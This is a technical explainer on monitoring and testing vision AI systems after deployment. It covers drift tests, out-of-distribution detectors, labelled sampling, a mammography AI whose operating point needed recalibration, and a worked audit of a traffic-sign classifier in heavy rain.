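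In some applications the correct answers arrive late. If a breast-screening model misses a cancer, the error may not be discovered until the next screening appointment, which in the UK is three years later. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) examined such delays with simulated mental-health data, at 300 cases a day. When true outcomes were available immediately, an alarm based on them went off soon after the classifier began to deteriorate, but when they took months or years to arrive, the alarm never went off during the simulation.

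Operators therefore need quicker checks that work without correct answers, as well as a regular sample of images that somebody labels by hand.

### Checking the conditions

The simplest check compares measured conditions with the description of the domain. The gate's controller reads the weather sensor, the light sensor and the position of the painted mark, and keeps the gate open if a value is out of range. A technician can understand every alarm, but the check covers only attributes that somebody listed and that a sensor can measure, so it misses the number of umbrellas, for example. *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022) is based on interviews with ten experts, mainly about driving systems. The difficulties it lists include finding conditions that a running system can check and monitoring a model without access to its internal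 calculations.

Software versions belong on the list of attributes too. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a breast-screening AI that began recalling about four times as many cases for further examination after an upgrade to the image-processing software. People could hardly see the change in image sharpness, but comparing version numbers would have revealed the upgrade immediately. The audit itself covered 498 UK mammography systems and found between two and seven versions of the workstation software in use for each model of machine.

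### Detecting unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each image is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a cut-off. Many detectors calculate this score from the vision model's outputs, for example how low its highest class probability is. Others measure how far the image's features (the numbers in the network's inner layers) are from those of the training images.

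*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such scores do not measure whether an image comes from a different source. A model trained to distinguish people from empty gateways has learned only what separates the two. It might output "no person" with high confidence when somebody carries a mattress through the gate, and the detector would then not flag the image. Developers also train models to ignore rain and noise. The better this works, the less rain affects the features, which makes the rain harder to detect.

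Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag rain. The same paper argues that many users would prefer a model that copes with mild changes to one that only reports them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), which deals with medical images, counters that some changes make an image unfit for the model, but admits that there is no universal boundary. For the gate, the description of the domain sets the boundary. The detector must accept rain of up to 50 mm/h and flag a lens with more than 20% of its view covered.

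The detector's test set therefore needs ordinary images, images with perturbations from inside the domain, and images from outside it. The "full-spectrum" benchmark used in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also counts altered images of familiar objects as in-domain. A detector tested only on telling clean photographs of familiar objects from photographs of unfamiliar ones might raise false alarms whenever it rains, even if the domain includes rain.

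A common score for detectors is FPR95, which *TASTE* (2026) defines as the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. The operator should check which images count as positive. If unusual images do, FPR95 is the share of ordinary images that cause false alarms; if ordinary images do, it is the share of unusual images that the detector misses. *TASTE* found that performance varied substantially between datasets and kinds of alteration, so a good published score does not replace a test with images from the gate.

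### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1% of images at the gate are outside the domain, and that the detector flags 95% of these and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 images:

- 100 are outside the domain, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 are inside the domain, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about one in six, are right. If the detector checks one image for each of 1,000 passages a day, the attendant gets 59 alarms, of which about 50 are false. The attendant will probably stop checking the alarms after a few days. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be about one false alarm a day, and nine out of ten alarms would be right.

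Requiring three flagged images in a row also reduces false alarms. If the detector's errors were independent, this rule would catch 0.95³ = 86% of the unusual scenes and give a false alarm for only 0.0125% of the ordinary ones. But a wet leaf on the lens may cause the detector to flag all three images, so the developer should measure the false alarm rate on continuous footage instead of calculating it.

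### Statistical tests for drift

A drift test compares a recent batch of images with a reference batch from around the time of release. It can detect a change that is invisible in any single image, such as gradual darkening as the lamps age. One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the two batches' cumulative distributions of a number such as brightness. Suppose the largest gap is at a brightness that 30% of the reference images and 45% of this month's images fall below. With 1,000 independent images in each batch, this gap of 15 percentage points is significant at the 5% level, because the threshold is about 6 points.

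Images have many dimensions, and Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, warn that tests can have little power on such data. Developers can instead test a few summaries, such as brightness or the share of images in which the model detects a person. They also have to allow for the seasons, because comparing images from November with a reference batch from June will show drift.

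Even a real change in the inputs may be harmless. Schweighofer and colleagues explain that the error rate cannot rise by more than the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, as long as the correct answer for each image stays the same. Suppose the share of people with umbrellas rises from 20% to 35% and nothing else changes. The distance is 0.15, so the miss rate can rise by at most 15 percentage points. If the camera misses 1% of people with umbrellas and 0.1% of the others, the actual rise is 0.135 points. The 15-point limit is far too loose to check a threshold of 1 in 2,000. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore recommend following a drift alarm with a spot check on recent labelled images.

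Drift tests can also miss a serious problem. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the classifier's precision (the share of its positive answers that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that worked without labels gave a reliable signal. One of them tested 22 features at every step and raised occasional alarms even before the drift began. The data were not images, but a vision system with many monitored features could have the same problem.

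A company with cameras at several sites should test each site separately. If one of ten equally busy sites starts detecting people in 10% of its images instead of 30%, the average over all ten falls only from 30% to 28%. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compared separate and central monitoring in a simulated network of hospitals with real breast images. Monitoring each hospital separately improved the F1 score for detecting drift, which accounts for both missed drift and false alarms, by 1.4 to 10.3%.

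### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate the accuracy itself. The simplest reweight earlier results to match current conditions. For the gate's early model, with miss rates of 0.2% in dry weather, 1.0% in rain and 4.0% in snow, the estimated overall miss rate rises from 0.34% to 0.52% in a month with 30% of passages in rain and 2% in snow. But this calculation would not reveal a scratched lens, because it assumes the miss rate in each condition has stayed the same.

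Other methods use the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. Suppose the car park has another camera that reports which spaces are free. At release it was right on 92% of images, against a threshold of 90%. A method called average thresholded confidence works as follows:

1. On labelled images from before release, the developer finds the cut-off that 92% of the confidence values exceed, say 0.70.
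2. In operation, the system counts the share of new images with a confidence above 0.70.
3. If that share is 88%, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested four methods that estimate a model's performance from its confidence. The tests covered 197 changed conditions, using artificially altered everyday photographs and skin images from several institutions. The estimates were wrong by an average of 4.4 to 10.4 percentage points, depending on the method. Adjusting the confidence separately for each class reduced these errors to between 2.9 and 9.8 points, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones.

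An error of 3 points is too large for the car park, where a fall of just over 2 points would breach the threshold. The methods did worst when the mix of classes changed. When the test contained only the two rarest classes of photograph, the average error was 27.0 points without the separate adjustment and 21.7 with it. Estimates of sensitivity, the share of a class that the model finds, were off by an average of 20.4 points without the adjustment and 15.0 with it. The methods are therefore useless for checking the gate's miss rate, although a sudden fall in an estimate is a good reason to label some images.

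*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such methods commonly assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, so they miss concept drift. If the library decides to count a space with a parked bicycle as occupied, only someone who knows the new rule can notice that some of the camera's answers are now wrong.

### Labelled samples

A person can tell from a picture of the car park which spaces are free. The operator should choose the images at random and hide the model's answers from the person who labels them. Checking only the images that caused an alarm would not reveal errors that the monitors missed.

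To notice a fall from 92% to 88% with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the operator needs about

n = [(1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.842 × √(0.88 × 0.12)) ÷ (0.92 − 0.88)]² = 324

labelled images. The alarm goes off if the model is right on 290 or fewer of them. This treats the 92% as exact. If it came from a release sample no larger than the new one, each sample needs about 695 images.

An alarm from this test is evidence that accuracy has fallen below 92%, but not that it is below the 90% threshold. Dolin and colleagues recommend testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount. With a tolerance of 2 points, detecting a true accuracy of 88% takes about 1,470 images. The operator can use the first test's smaller sample as an early warning and the larger one to decide whether the camera still meets its criterion.

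If the operator repeats the smaller test on a new sample every week and the model stays at 92%, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%. Lowering the significance level of each test from 5% to 0.1% reduces this chance to about 5%, but each weekly sample then needs about 770 images.

A sequential test avoids this by accumulating evidence from week to week. In one such test, CUSUM (cumulative sum), the operator keeps a running score. For the parking camera, each wrong answer adds 0.405 and each right answer subtracts 0.044, but the score never goes below zero. Each change is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability at 88% accuracy divided by its probability at 92%. The score therefore tends to fall at 92% accuracy and rise at 88%.

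Suppose the operator labels 100 images a week and sets the alarm at a score of 6.65. By a standard approximation, the chance of a false alarm is about 5% a year, and a fall to 88% triggers the alarm after about 600 images, or six weeks, on average. A fall to 60% would trigger it after about 50 images. The operator labels less than a third as many images as with the weekly test of 324, but takes longer to notice a small fall.

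*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tested a CUSUM chart for monitoring the sensitivity of a model for mammograms (breast X-rays). After 100 ordinary batches, the researchers added more images from groups of women for whom the model worked less well. The chart produced few false alarms and detected the change quickly, but the method required data on which women had cancer.

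CUSUM is less useful for the gate because, at 1 miss in 2,000, a weekly sample of 100 people would contain one miss every 20 weeks on average. The staged tests with a dummy are therefore still necessary.

### Turning a check into a criterion

A monitor needs its own criterion, with a detection rate, a false alarm rate, a time limit and a response. The gate and the parking camera might have these:

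| Check | Detection | False alarms | Time limit | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate: more than 20% of the lens covered | At least 95% of staged cases | At most one a month | 2 seconds | The gate stays open until a technician cleans the lens |
| Gate: image outside the domain | At least 95% of staged cases | At most 0.1% of in-domain images | 1 second | The gate stays open; the attendant checks the gateway and closes it by hand |
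| Parking: drift in the share of spaces reported free | At least 80% of shifts of 10 points | At most two a year | 1 week | An engineer labels 324 recent images within three days |
| Parking: estimated accuracy below 85% | At least 80% of falls to 80% | At most two a year | 1 day | The same |
| Parking: CUSUM on labelled images | A fall from 92% to 88% | 5% chance a year | Six weeks on average | An engineer labels 1,470 images within two weeks; below the threshold, the display goes off |

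The time limit for detecting an error depends on the harm the error could cause. A closing gate moves 30 cm per second, so a detector that took ten seconds would be too slow. A parking display can be slightly wrong for weeks without hurting anybody.

The tester has to check these rates before release. By the same calculation as in verification, the detection rate requires 59 independent staged cases without a miss, and the false alarm rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000 independent in-domain images without an alarm. Those images must include some with rain and some with drops on the lens.

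Handing over to a person works only if someone is there to take over. AESIA recommends that the system alert the people responsible and shut down automatically if they do not respond within a safe time. For the gate, shutting down means staying open. A car on a motorway has no such easy option, because switching off the driver assistance may be the most dangerous response if the driver is not paying attention.

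False alarms also add up across monitors. A company with 20 monitors that each raise one false alarm a year gets a false alarm every two or three weeks. Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. These methods work well for alarms that lead an engineer to investigate. But the gate should still stay open after every alarm about a covered lens, however many other monitors the company runs.

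### A breast-screening model with outdated settings

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision system whose behaviour changed in real use. Between November 2023 and February 2024, Google's mammography AI processed 9,266 cases from 12 screening sites in London. It ran silently, so its results did not affect any woman's care. The researchers had used historical data from 2016 to set its operating point, the score above which it recommends a recall.

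After about two weeks, they checked the recall rate because they did not yet know the women's outcomes. It was far above that of the first human reader, so they changed the operating point:

| | AI before the change | First reader before | AI after the change | First reader after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

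The target was an AI recall rate at most 2 percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 just met it, while service 2's rate was still more than 5 points above the first reader's.

The model still ranked cases by risk as well as before. Its AUROC for cancers found at screening was 0.98 in both the older data and the silent trial. However, the old operating point no longer suited the new images. Newer X-ray machines probably contributed, since in the older data the AI recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Kelly and colleagues also mention changes in the readers' behaviour and in the mix of cases.

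The recall rate was a good quick check here because it revealed the problem within two weeks. It is a poor measure of safety because a model could recall the usual number of women and still miss more cancers. Raising the operating point reduces recalls but may cause the model to miss more cancers, so the developer has to check the detection rate again when outcomes become available.

de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, reached a similar conclusion with data from another UK screening programme. With a separate threshold for each software version, the AI would have recalled 277 of 303 cancers found at screening, or 91.4%. They recommend checking thresholds in every new clinical setting and monitoring the AI for consistency afterwards.

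### What regulators expect after release

According to Dolin and colleagues, guidelines from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, emphasise continued evaluation of medical software, including statistically valid monitoring of its performance in real use. However, a review they cite found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA. Kelly and colleagues also call for regulatory frameworks that include predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer agrees in advance with the regulator which changes it may make and how it will test them. Such a plan could cover the change of operating point in London.

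For high-risk systems in the European Union, AESIA treats robustness monitoring as part of the AI Act's post-market monitoring. According to its guide, the provider should supply the monitoring functions and a channel for reporting errors, while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has to watch the results and report problems. For the gate, the contract should name the person who does the deployer's monitoring, because a library may not have anyone who knows what a drift alarm means.

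A regulator can also investigate cars already on the road. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek, describes an investigation of Tesla's driver assistance by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal, in which glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras' performance. NHTSA is also examining why a warning about degraded performance changed from red to yellow and lost its sound in 2024. In July 2026 the investigation was at the last stage before NHTSA either closes it or pushes for a recall, so it had not established what caused the crashes.

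### When to test again

The operator should repeat tests at regular intervals and after any change that could invalidate an earlier result:

| Change | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New or retrained model | All verification criteria, on new images |
| New operating point | The criteria for both misses and false alarms |
| New camera, chip or image-processing software | Verification with images from the new equipment |
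| Camera moved, or a new site | Validation, to see whether the old recordings still represent the use |
| Wider domain of use | The description of the domain, then verification and validation for the added conditions |
| Drift alarm confirmed by labelled images | The criteria for the affected condition |

New equipment needs its own test even if the supplier has published good results. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* notes that most studies of screening AI used one site and one device.

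Schweighofer and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the risk that an inadequate model passes by chance as updates are tested repeatedly. In fixed sequence testing, each update must pass at the 5% level, and after one failure no later update can pass. This is too rigid for a product that will be updated for ten years. In the fallback procedure, the developer divides the 5% among the planned updates, for example 1% for each of five. If the first update passes, its 1% carries over, and the second needs to pass only at the 2% level. After a failure, the next update starts again at 1%.

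A stricter significance level requires more images. For a model with a true accuracy of 92% and a threshold of 90%, the test needs 1,300 images at the 5% level and about 2,150 at the 1% level. Combining several small updates into one reduces the number of images needed, so it is preferable unless one of the updates fixes a dangerous fault.

### From a field failure to a new criterion

Suppose the gate touches a person at dusk while a waiting car's headlamps shine into the lens. Nobody is hurt. The operator keeps the gate open at dusk for now and saves the footage, the sensor readings and the software versions before the system overwrites them. The developer then has to find out why the existing criteria did not prevent the accident:

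- If the criteria already cover headlamps, the model may have deteriorated, or the accident may be one of the permitted misses.
- If headlamps are in the domain but no test includes them, a verification criterion is missing.
- If the domain excludes them, the monitor should have kept the gate open.

Here the list of light conditions specified only the lux level at the gate and overlooked glare. Bottom-up derivation can fill this kind of gap. A new criterion might be: "The model misses at most 1 in 2,000 people at 3 to 8 m, at 5 to 50 lux, with the headlamps of a car 5 to 10 m away in the frame." The developer tests this criterion with many people and several kinds of headlamp, because a model can learn to handle one recorded accident without handling headlamps in general. The developer may add the original footage to the training data, but can then no longer use it as a test.

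AESIA recommends recording the cause of each problem, whether the fix is permanent or temporary, and how well it worked. The developer should also ask the operators of similar gates whether their cameras face waiting cars, and keep the new criterion for all later versions of the model.

### Models that keep learning

A model that learns from new images can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. ISO/IEC therefore requires testing an updated model on both the old and the new data distribution. Suppose the gate's model learns from a snowy January:

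| Share of people detected | Before the update | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New snow images | 90% | 97% |
| Old summer images | 98% | 91% |
| Old autumn images | 97% | 96% |

The average over the three sets barely changes, from 95.0% to 94.7%. Testing only on new images would suggest a clear improvement, but the model would fail in June. AESIA suggests reporting backward transfer, a measure of how learning something new affects earlier tasks. Here it is the average change on the two old sets, (−7 − 1) ÷ 2 = −4 percentage points. This average can also hide a failure on one set, so the model should have to meet the threshold on each set.

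The old test images must stay out of training, and the developer should set aside some new images for testing before training the model on the rest. Some old images may become irrelevant when the domain changes. For example, if the library replaces the gate's lamps, images taken under the old lamps no longer represent the gate's operating conditions. The developer can remove them from the test set but should record the reason.

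Retraining the model on its own answers is especially risky. If the camera misses a person in a dark coat and stores the image as "no person", the next update will make the model more likely to miss people in dark coats. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible when they could lead to biased outputs. The gate's developer can do this by having people label the training images, including a random sample of those in which the camera detected nobody.

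The safest arrangement is to let a copy of the model learn while the tested version controls the gate. The copy can process the same images in the background, as Google's system did in London, and replace the tested version only after it has met every criterion.

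## Worked example: a traffic sign classifier in heavy rain

Requirement 7 in the German catalogue of 50 requirements reads, "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." It does not specify a condition, metric or threshold. Alagarswamy and colleagues defined all three for a traffic sign classifier and tested the model, which failed. Few published audits go from a generic requirement to a verdict, but this one falls well short of what a carmaker would need before release.

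The requirement goes back to ISO 26262. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) lists test methods from the standard that the team drew on, including fault injection, stress tests and tests derived from field experience. A stress test might overload the processor for conventional software, or expose a camera to heavy rain.

### One use case out of ten

The team listed ten driving functions and rated each on five criteria: safety relevance, complexity, how easily someone could attack the AI, the resources needed to build an example, and how far the results would apply to other functions.

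The team dropped global path planning, driver monitoring and behaviour prediction because attacks on the AI in these functions seemed unrealistic. They also dropped collision avoidance, lane changing, adaptive cruise control and map-based localisation, which needed larger models and had fewer public datasets. That left lane keeping, road user detection and a traffic sign assistant. They chose the sign assistant because it was the easiest to build and test, although they rated its safety relevance low and that of the other two high.

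This was a reasonable choice for a first trial, but the result is weak evidence about a pedestrian detector. A team concerned only with weather and light should not copy the filter for attacks, because it removed driver monitoring, which often relies on a camera that has to work at night.

### The system

The assistant has one forward-facing colour camera. A detector draws a box around each sign in the picture, and a classifier identifies the sign in each box. The assistant shows the sign to the driver but does not control the car. The team expected the assistant to fall under level A, the lowest risk level in ISO 26262, if another system used its output to regulate the car's speed. They therefore selected requirements that are "highly recommended" at that level.

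The team built and tested only the classifier. It is a ResNet-18, a common baseline network, trained on a public dataset with 43 classes of German signs. The team did not augment the training data with altered copies of the images, such as rainy or blurred ones. According to von Twickel, the classifier is right on more than 99% of ordinary images.

### Parameters, procedure and verdict

The audit has three steps for each requirement. The auditor chooses the parameters and justifies them, describes the test procedure, and gives a verdict of pass or fail. Alagarswamy and colleagues did this for two readings of "worst case":

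| Step | Heavy rain | Digital attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | Accuracy above 90% in heavy rain | Accuracy above 90% under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.3 |
| Procedure | Add simulated rain to 2,580 images and count the correct answers | Let the attack alter 2,580 images and count the correct answers |
| Result | 2,031 correct (78.7%) | 552 correct (21.4%) |
| Verdict | Fail | Fail |

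The procedure for rain allows either photographs taken in heavy rain or clear images with rain added by software, as long as the model did not train on them and they include every class. The team used the rain transformation from Albumentations, a software library for altering images.

The failure in rain is too large to be explained by sampling error. The standard error is √(0.787 × 0.213 ÷ 2,580), or 0.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 77.1% to 80.3%. This assumes that the images are independent. If they showed each physical sign six times and the results for one sign had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 740 independent images. The interval would then run from 76% to 82%, still far below 90%.

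The same classifier met the requirements on independent datasets and on explanations. For the explanations, the team used a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the answer. They found that the classifier relied mainly on the centre, where the sign is, even though it misread about one rainy sign in five.

### The attack result

The 21% is harder to interpret than the 79%. The budget limits how much the attack algorithm may change the pixels. Alagarswamy and colleagues do not specify how they measured the 0.3:

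- If it is the most that any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1, each value can move by 76 of the 255 steps. The attack could then erase any contrast of up to 152 steps, which might make some signs unreadable for people too.
- If it limits the Euclidean distance between the two images, the values in an image of 32 by 32 pixels change by only about 1.4 steps each on average, and nobody would notice.

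A model that fails in the second case is much weaker than one that fails in the first. The paper also omits the number of steps and restarts, so another auditor could not repeat the test. A longer search might bring the result below 21%.

The threshold also needs its own justification. The team used 90% for both rain and attacks, but a driver meets rain however well the car is protected, while this attack requires access to the digital image inside the car. Someone with that access could probably change the display directly. Alagarswamy and colleagues consider physical attacks, which alter the surroundings, a larger threat and more important to test. Hammerschmidt, in *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*, gives the example of a manipulated 60 sign that a car might read as 120.

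An accuracy test cannot detect every physical attack. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes attackers projecting traffic signs onto the walls of buildings. If a classifier reads a projected 100 as 100, its answer counts as correct in the test, but the driver sees a speed limit that doesn't exist. Detecting this attack requires checking the context, such as whether a sign could stand at that position.

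### Objections to the rain criterion

Alagarswamy and colleagues say that their parameters only demonstrate the method, and that experts would need to justify them for real use. An auditor who received the same criterion for a product should object to several points.

The team justifies its requirement by saying that heavy rain is common in Germany and that 90% accuracy still makes the assistant reliable enough. The first is a good reason to test rain, but the team only asserts that 90% is enough, without saying how many wrong signs a driver would see or what harm they could do.

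The paper uses "worst-case error" for both the heavy rain and the permitted loss of accuracy. A use-case requirement should specify the rain conditions and the accuracy limit separately. Otherwise, a developer could meet the limit by redefining the worst case as light rain.

**The intensity of the simulated rain is unknown.** Nobody can tell whether it corresponds to 10 or 100 mm/h, and Alagarswamy and colleagues want experts to check the strength and structure of the drops. Images that show only the sign add another problem. A distant sign has more rain in front of it than a near one, but the software has no data on the distance or on how wet the windscreen is.

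**Average accuracy can hide a class that the model always misreads.** The rain test probably used 60 images per class, because its 2,580 images equal 43 × 60 and the team used 60 random images per class for the explanations. If so, the 549 errors could include every image in nine classes, with nine errors left over for the other 34. The paper does not break the result down by class. Even if it did, 60 images would be too few to settle whether a class meets the threshold. A class with 54 correct answers scores 90%, but the 95% interval extends about eight percentage points in either direction.

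**Requirement 7 in the catalogue applies to the entire system, but the audit tested only the classifier**, on images that already showed the sign. If a detector found 90% of signs in the same rain, the assistant would read between 69% and 79% of all signs correctly, depending on how often the detector and the classifier fail on the same signs. It could do worse if rain made the detector draw its boxes off-centre, since Berghoff and colleagues found that shifting and scaling signs caused further errors.

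A smaller fault is that von Twickel's slides number some requirements inconsistently, which weakens traceability. The requirement for independent datasets is number 30 on one page and number 14 on another, and the one for explanations is listed as both 33 and 32. Anyone who files test results by number could attach them to the wrong requirement.

None of these objections changes the result, because the classifier's accuracy is so far below the threshold that it would still fail with a slightly lower threshold or a different sample. The objections would matter for a model that scored 91%.

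### What AIMobilityAudit changed

The follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was supposed to address some of these gaps. The aims von Twickel listed in June 2023 included testing more complex systems, applying the requirements to industrial-quality systems, checking how well current countermeasures work, and writing a technical guideline for vehicle approval. B2B Cyber Security gave September 2024 as the project's end date.

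According to the consultancy ADVISORI's *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, the AIMobilityAudit project developed a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria. On 20 January 2025, BSI submitted such a process to the United Nations working party on automated and connected vehicles, under the title *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive* (2025). The catalogue entry does not name the project, but the subject and date fit. The submission also fits Hammerschmidt's earlier report that BSI and ZF wanted a guideline that could serve as a basis for international vehicle rules.

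The main change is therefore from a list of requirements to a method for making them specific. That is the right direction, because requirement 7 lacked a way to turn "worst case" into a rain rate and "allowed" into a number. But the method still leaves those decisions to the developer, and since its title refers to security, it may be more useful for attacks than for rain. The 90% threshold and the 79% result both date from the preparatory project, so neither is an official benchmark for sign recognition.

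usd's *A5* describes the first criteria in BSI's newer draft audit framework as independent of technology and application, so a developer would again have to adapt them to the camera.

### Completing the requirement

The rest of this example is invented, including the assistant, its thresholds and its test plan. Alagarswamy and colleagues tested none of it.

Suppose a carmaker wants to sell a sign assistant in Germany that can display eight speed limits. Its use-case requirement is: "In rain of up to 50 mm/h, the assistant shall display the speed limit on every sign that the car passes. In heavier rain, it shall display that sign recognition is unavailable." Stop signs and other signs would need their own requirements, because misreading them causes different harm.

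The harm an error causes depends on the driver, who can usually read the sign too. A sign missed by the assistant can still cause harm because the display keeps showing the old limit, such as 100 after the car has entered an 80 zone. The carmaker therefore counts a sign as an error whenever the display does not show its limit after the car has passed it, whether the detector or the classifier caused the error.

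The threshold for the classifier follows in four steps:

1. A typical driver passes 100 speed limit signs a year in heavy rain. The carmaker accepts one error a year, so the whole system may fail on 1% of signs.
2. The carmaker allows the detector half of this and expects it to miss at most 0.5% of signs completely.
3. For each sign that the detector finds, the classifier gets five images. The display changes if at least three of the five answers agree. With an error rate of p per image, the classifier fails to get three right with a probability of 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵, if the errors are independent.
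4. This probability is 0.5% when p is about 8.3%. The classifier therefore needs an accuracy of about 92% on single images.

The audit's 90% was nearly high enough for a system like this one. At 90%, the classifier would fail on 0.86% of the signs it receives, and together with the detector's misses, the system would exceed its 1% limit. At the 78.7% that the real classifier achieved, it would fail on 6.8%.

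The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful in rain because one sheet of spray can spoil all five images. It was also doubtful for Pai's sign detector. Meeting the classifier's threshold is therefore only a preliminary test. The decisive test is run in real rain and scored by whole signs rather than single images. In the table, "heavy rain" means 7.6 to 50 mm/h, averaged over one minute.

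| Criterion | Condition | Metric | Threshold | Data | Response to a failure | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R7-VER-1 | Simulated heavy rain | Classifier's accuracy for each speed limit | Above 92%, at the 5% significance level | 400 images per limit, each of a different sign; at least 378 correct | Retrain the model and test it on new images | Model developer |
| R7-VER-2 | Real heavy rain; camera, detector and classifier together | Share of signs whose limit the display does not show | At most 1%, with 95% confidence | 473 different signs, at most one error | No release for heavy rain | Test engineer |
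| R7-VER-3 | Real heavy rain, no speed limit sign in view | Number of limits displayed without a sign | At most one in 5 hours, with 95% confidence | 15 hours of driving without one | Correct the detector and record new drives | Test engineer |
| R7-VAL-1 | Rain of 7.6, 25 and 50 mm/h, real and simulated | Classifier's simulated error rate plus the upper limit of the gap to real rain | At most 8% at each rate | 400 real and 400 simulated images at each rate | Use only real rain in R7-VER-1 | Safety engineer |
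| R7-VAL-2 | Heavy rain on customers' routes | Share of drives at night, behind lorries and with worn wipers | No higher than in the recordings for R7-VER-2 | Three months of footage from 50 cars | Record the missing drives and repeat R7-VER-2 | Safety engineer |
| R7-OP-1 | Rain above 50 mm/h | Share of cases in which the display reports "unavailable" within 5 seconds | At least 95% | 59 staged cases without a miss, at different speeds | Correct the rain check before release | Test engineer |
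| R7-OP-2 | Rain of up to 50 mm/h, after release | Share of driving time in which the display reports "unavailable" | At most 5% | Monthly logs from customers' cars | Recalibrate the rain check and repeat R7-OP-1 | Fleet engineer |
| R7-OP-3 | Heavy rain, after release | Errors among signs that a person has labelled | Fewer than 6 in 200 | 200 random signs each quarter | Report "unavailable" in all heavy rain until a new version passes | Fleet engineer |

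### Why the rows differ

R7-VER-1 takes little effort because the developer can add rain to existing photographs. A good model will rarely fail because each limit is tested separately. If it classifies 97% of images correctly for every limit, it passes all eight tests about 98% of the time. The images should come from the assistant's own detector, so that they include badly centred boxes.

R7-VER-2 is the expensive test, because every sign must be different and the recordings should come from many separate showers. The outcome also depends partly on luck. Even a system that gets only 1 sign in 500 wrong has about a 24% chance of making two or more errors among 473 signs, and so failing the test. The detector's boxes and the classifier's five answers should therefore be stored for every sign during the test drives, so that the developer can see which part to improve if the system fails.

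The first validation criterion uses the same rule for accepting a simulation as the people counter example used for low sun. Suppose the classifier misreads 4% of the simulated images at 25 mm/h of rain and 5% of the real ones. The gap is 1 percentage point, and its upper limit is 3.4 points. Adding that limit to the 4% gives a total of 7.4%, so the simulation passes. If the classifier misread 6% of the real images, the total would be 8.5% and the simulation would fail.

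Comparing sample images by eye would not be enough, since the rain in the published audit also looks like rain.

### The rain check in the car

Many cars have a rain sensor that controls the wipers, but the carmaker cannot use its signal directly. The sensor responds to water hitting the windscreen, and in the same shower more water hits the windscreen at 130 km/h than at 50 km/h. A fixed cut-off would switch the assistant off too early on the motorway and too late in town. The carmaker has to calibrate the sensor against a rain gauge at several speeds, which is why R7-OP-1 requires staged cases at different speeds.

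A rain sensor also misses spray from a lorry in front if the water reaches the camera's part of the windscreen but not the sensor's. A second check can use the camera image itself, for example by measuring how much contrast remains along the edges of the road. The display should show "unavailable" if either check raises an alarm.

R7-OP-2 is necessary because a display that always reported "unavailable" would pass R7-OP-1. It would fail R7-OP-3, but that check covers only heavy rain and takes place once a quarter. The problem would show up sooner in the monthly logs for R7-OP-2, which also cover light rain.

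The labelled sample in R7-OP-3 is too small to confirm the 1% threshold, but it can reveal a clear deterioration. A sample of 200 signs contains six or more errors about 1.6% of the time if the error rate is still 1%, and about 94% of the time if the rate has risen to 5%. The carmaker needs the consent of the owners whose cars supply the footage. It should choose the signs from a map instead of the assistant's log, because the log omits signs that the detector missed.

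### What the published classifier would need

The classifier from the audit was 78.7% accurate in simulated rain, so it would almost certainly fail R7-VER-1, and the carmaker could skip the drives in real rain and save their cost. The obvious first remedy is to retrain the classifier on rainy images, because the original training included none. As with fog, the rain in those images should not come from the simulation used in the test.

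If retraining is not enough, the carmaker can narrow the domain of use and have the display show "unavailable" once rain reaches 7.6 mm/h. The driver then loses the assistant in the weather that makes signs hardest to read. The carmaker would also have to repeat R7-OP-1 at the new limit, because the driver's protection would depend on a rain check that the team had tested only in much heavier rain.
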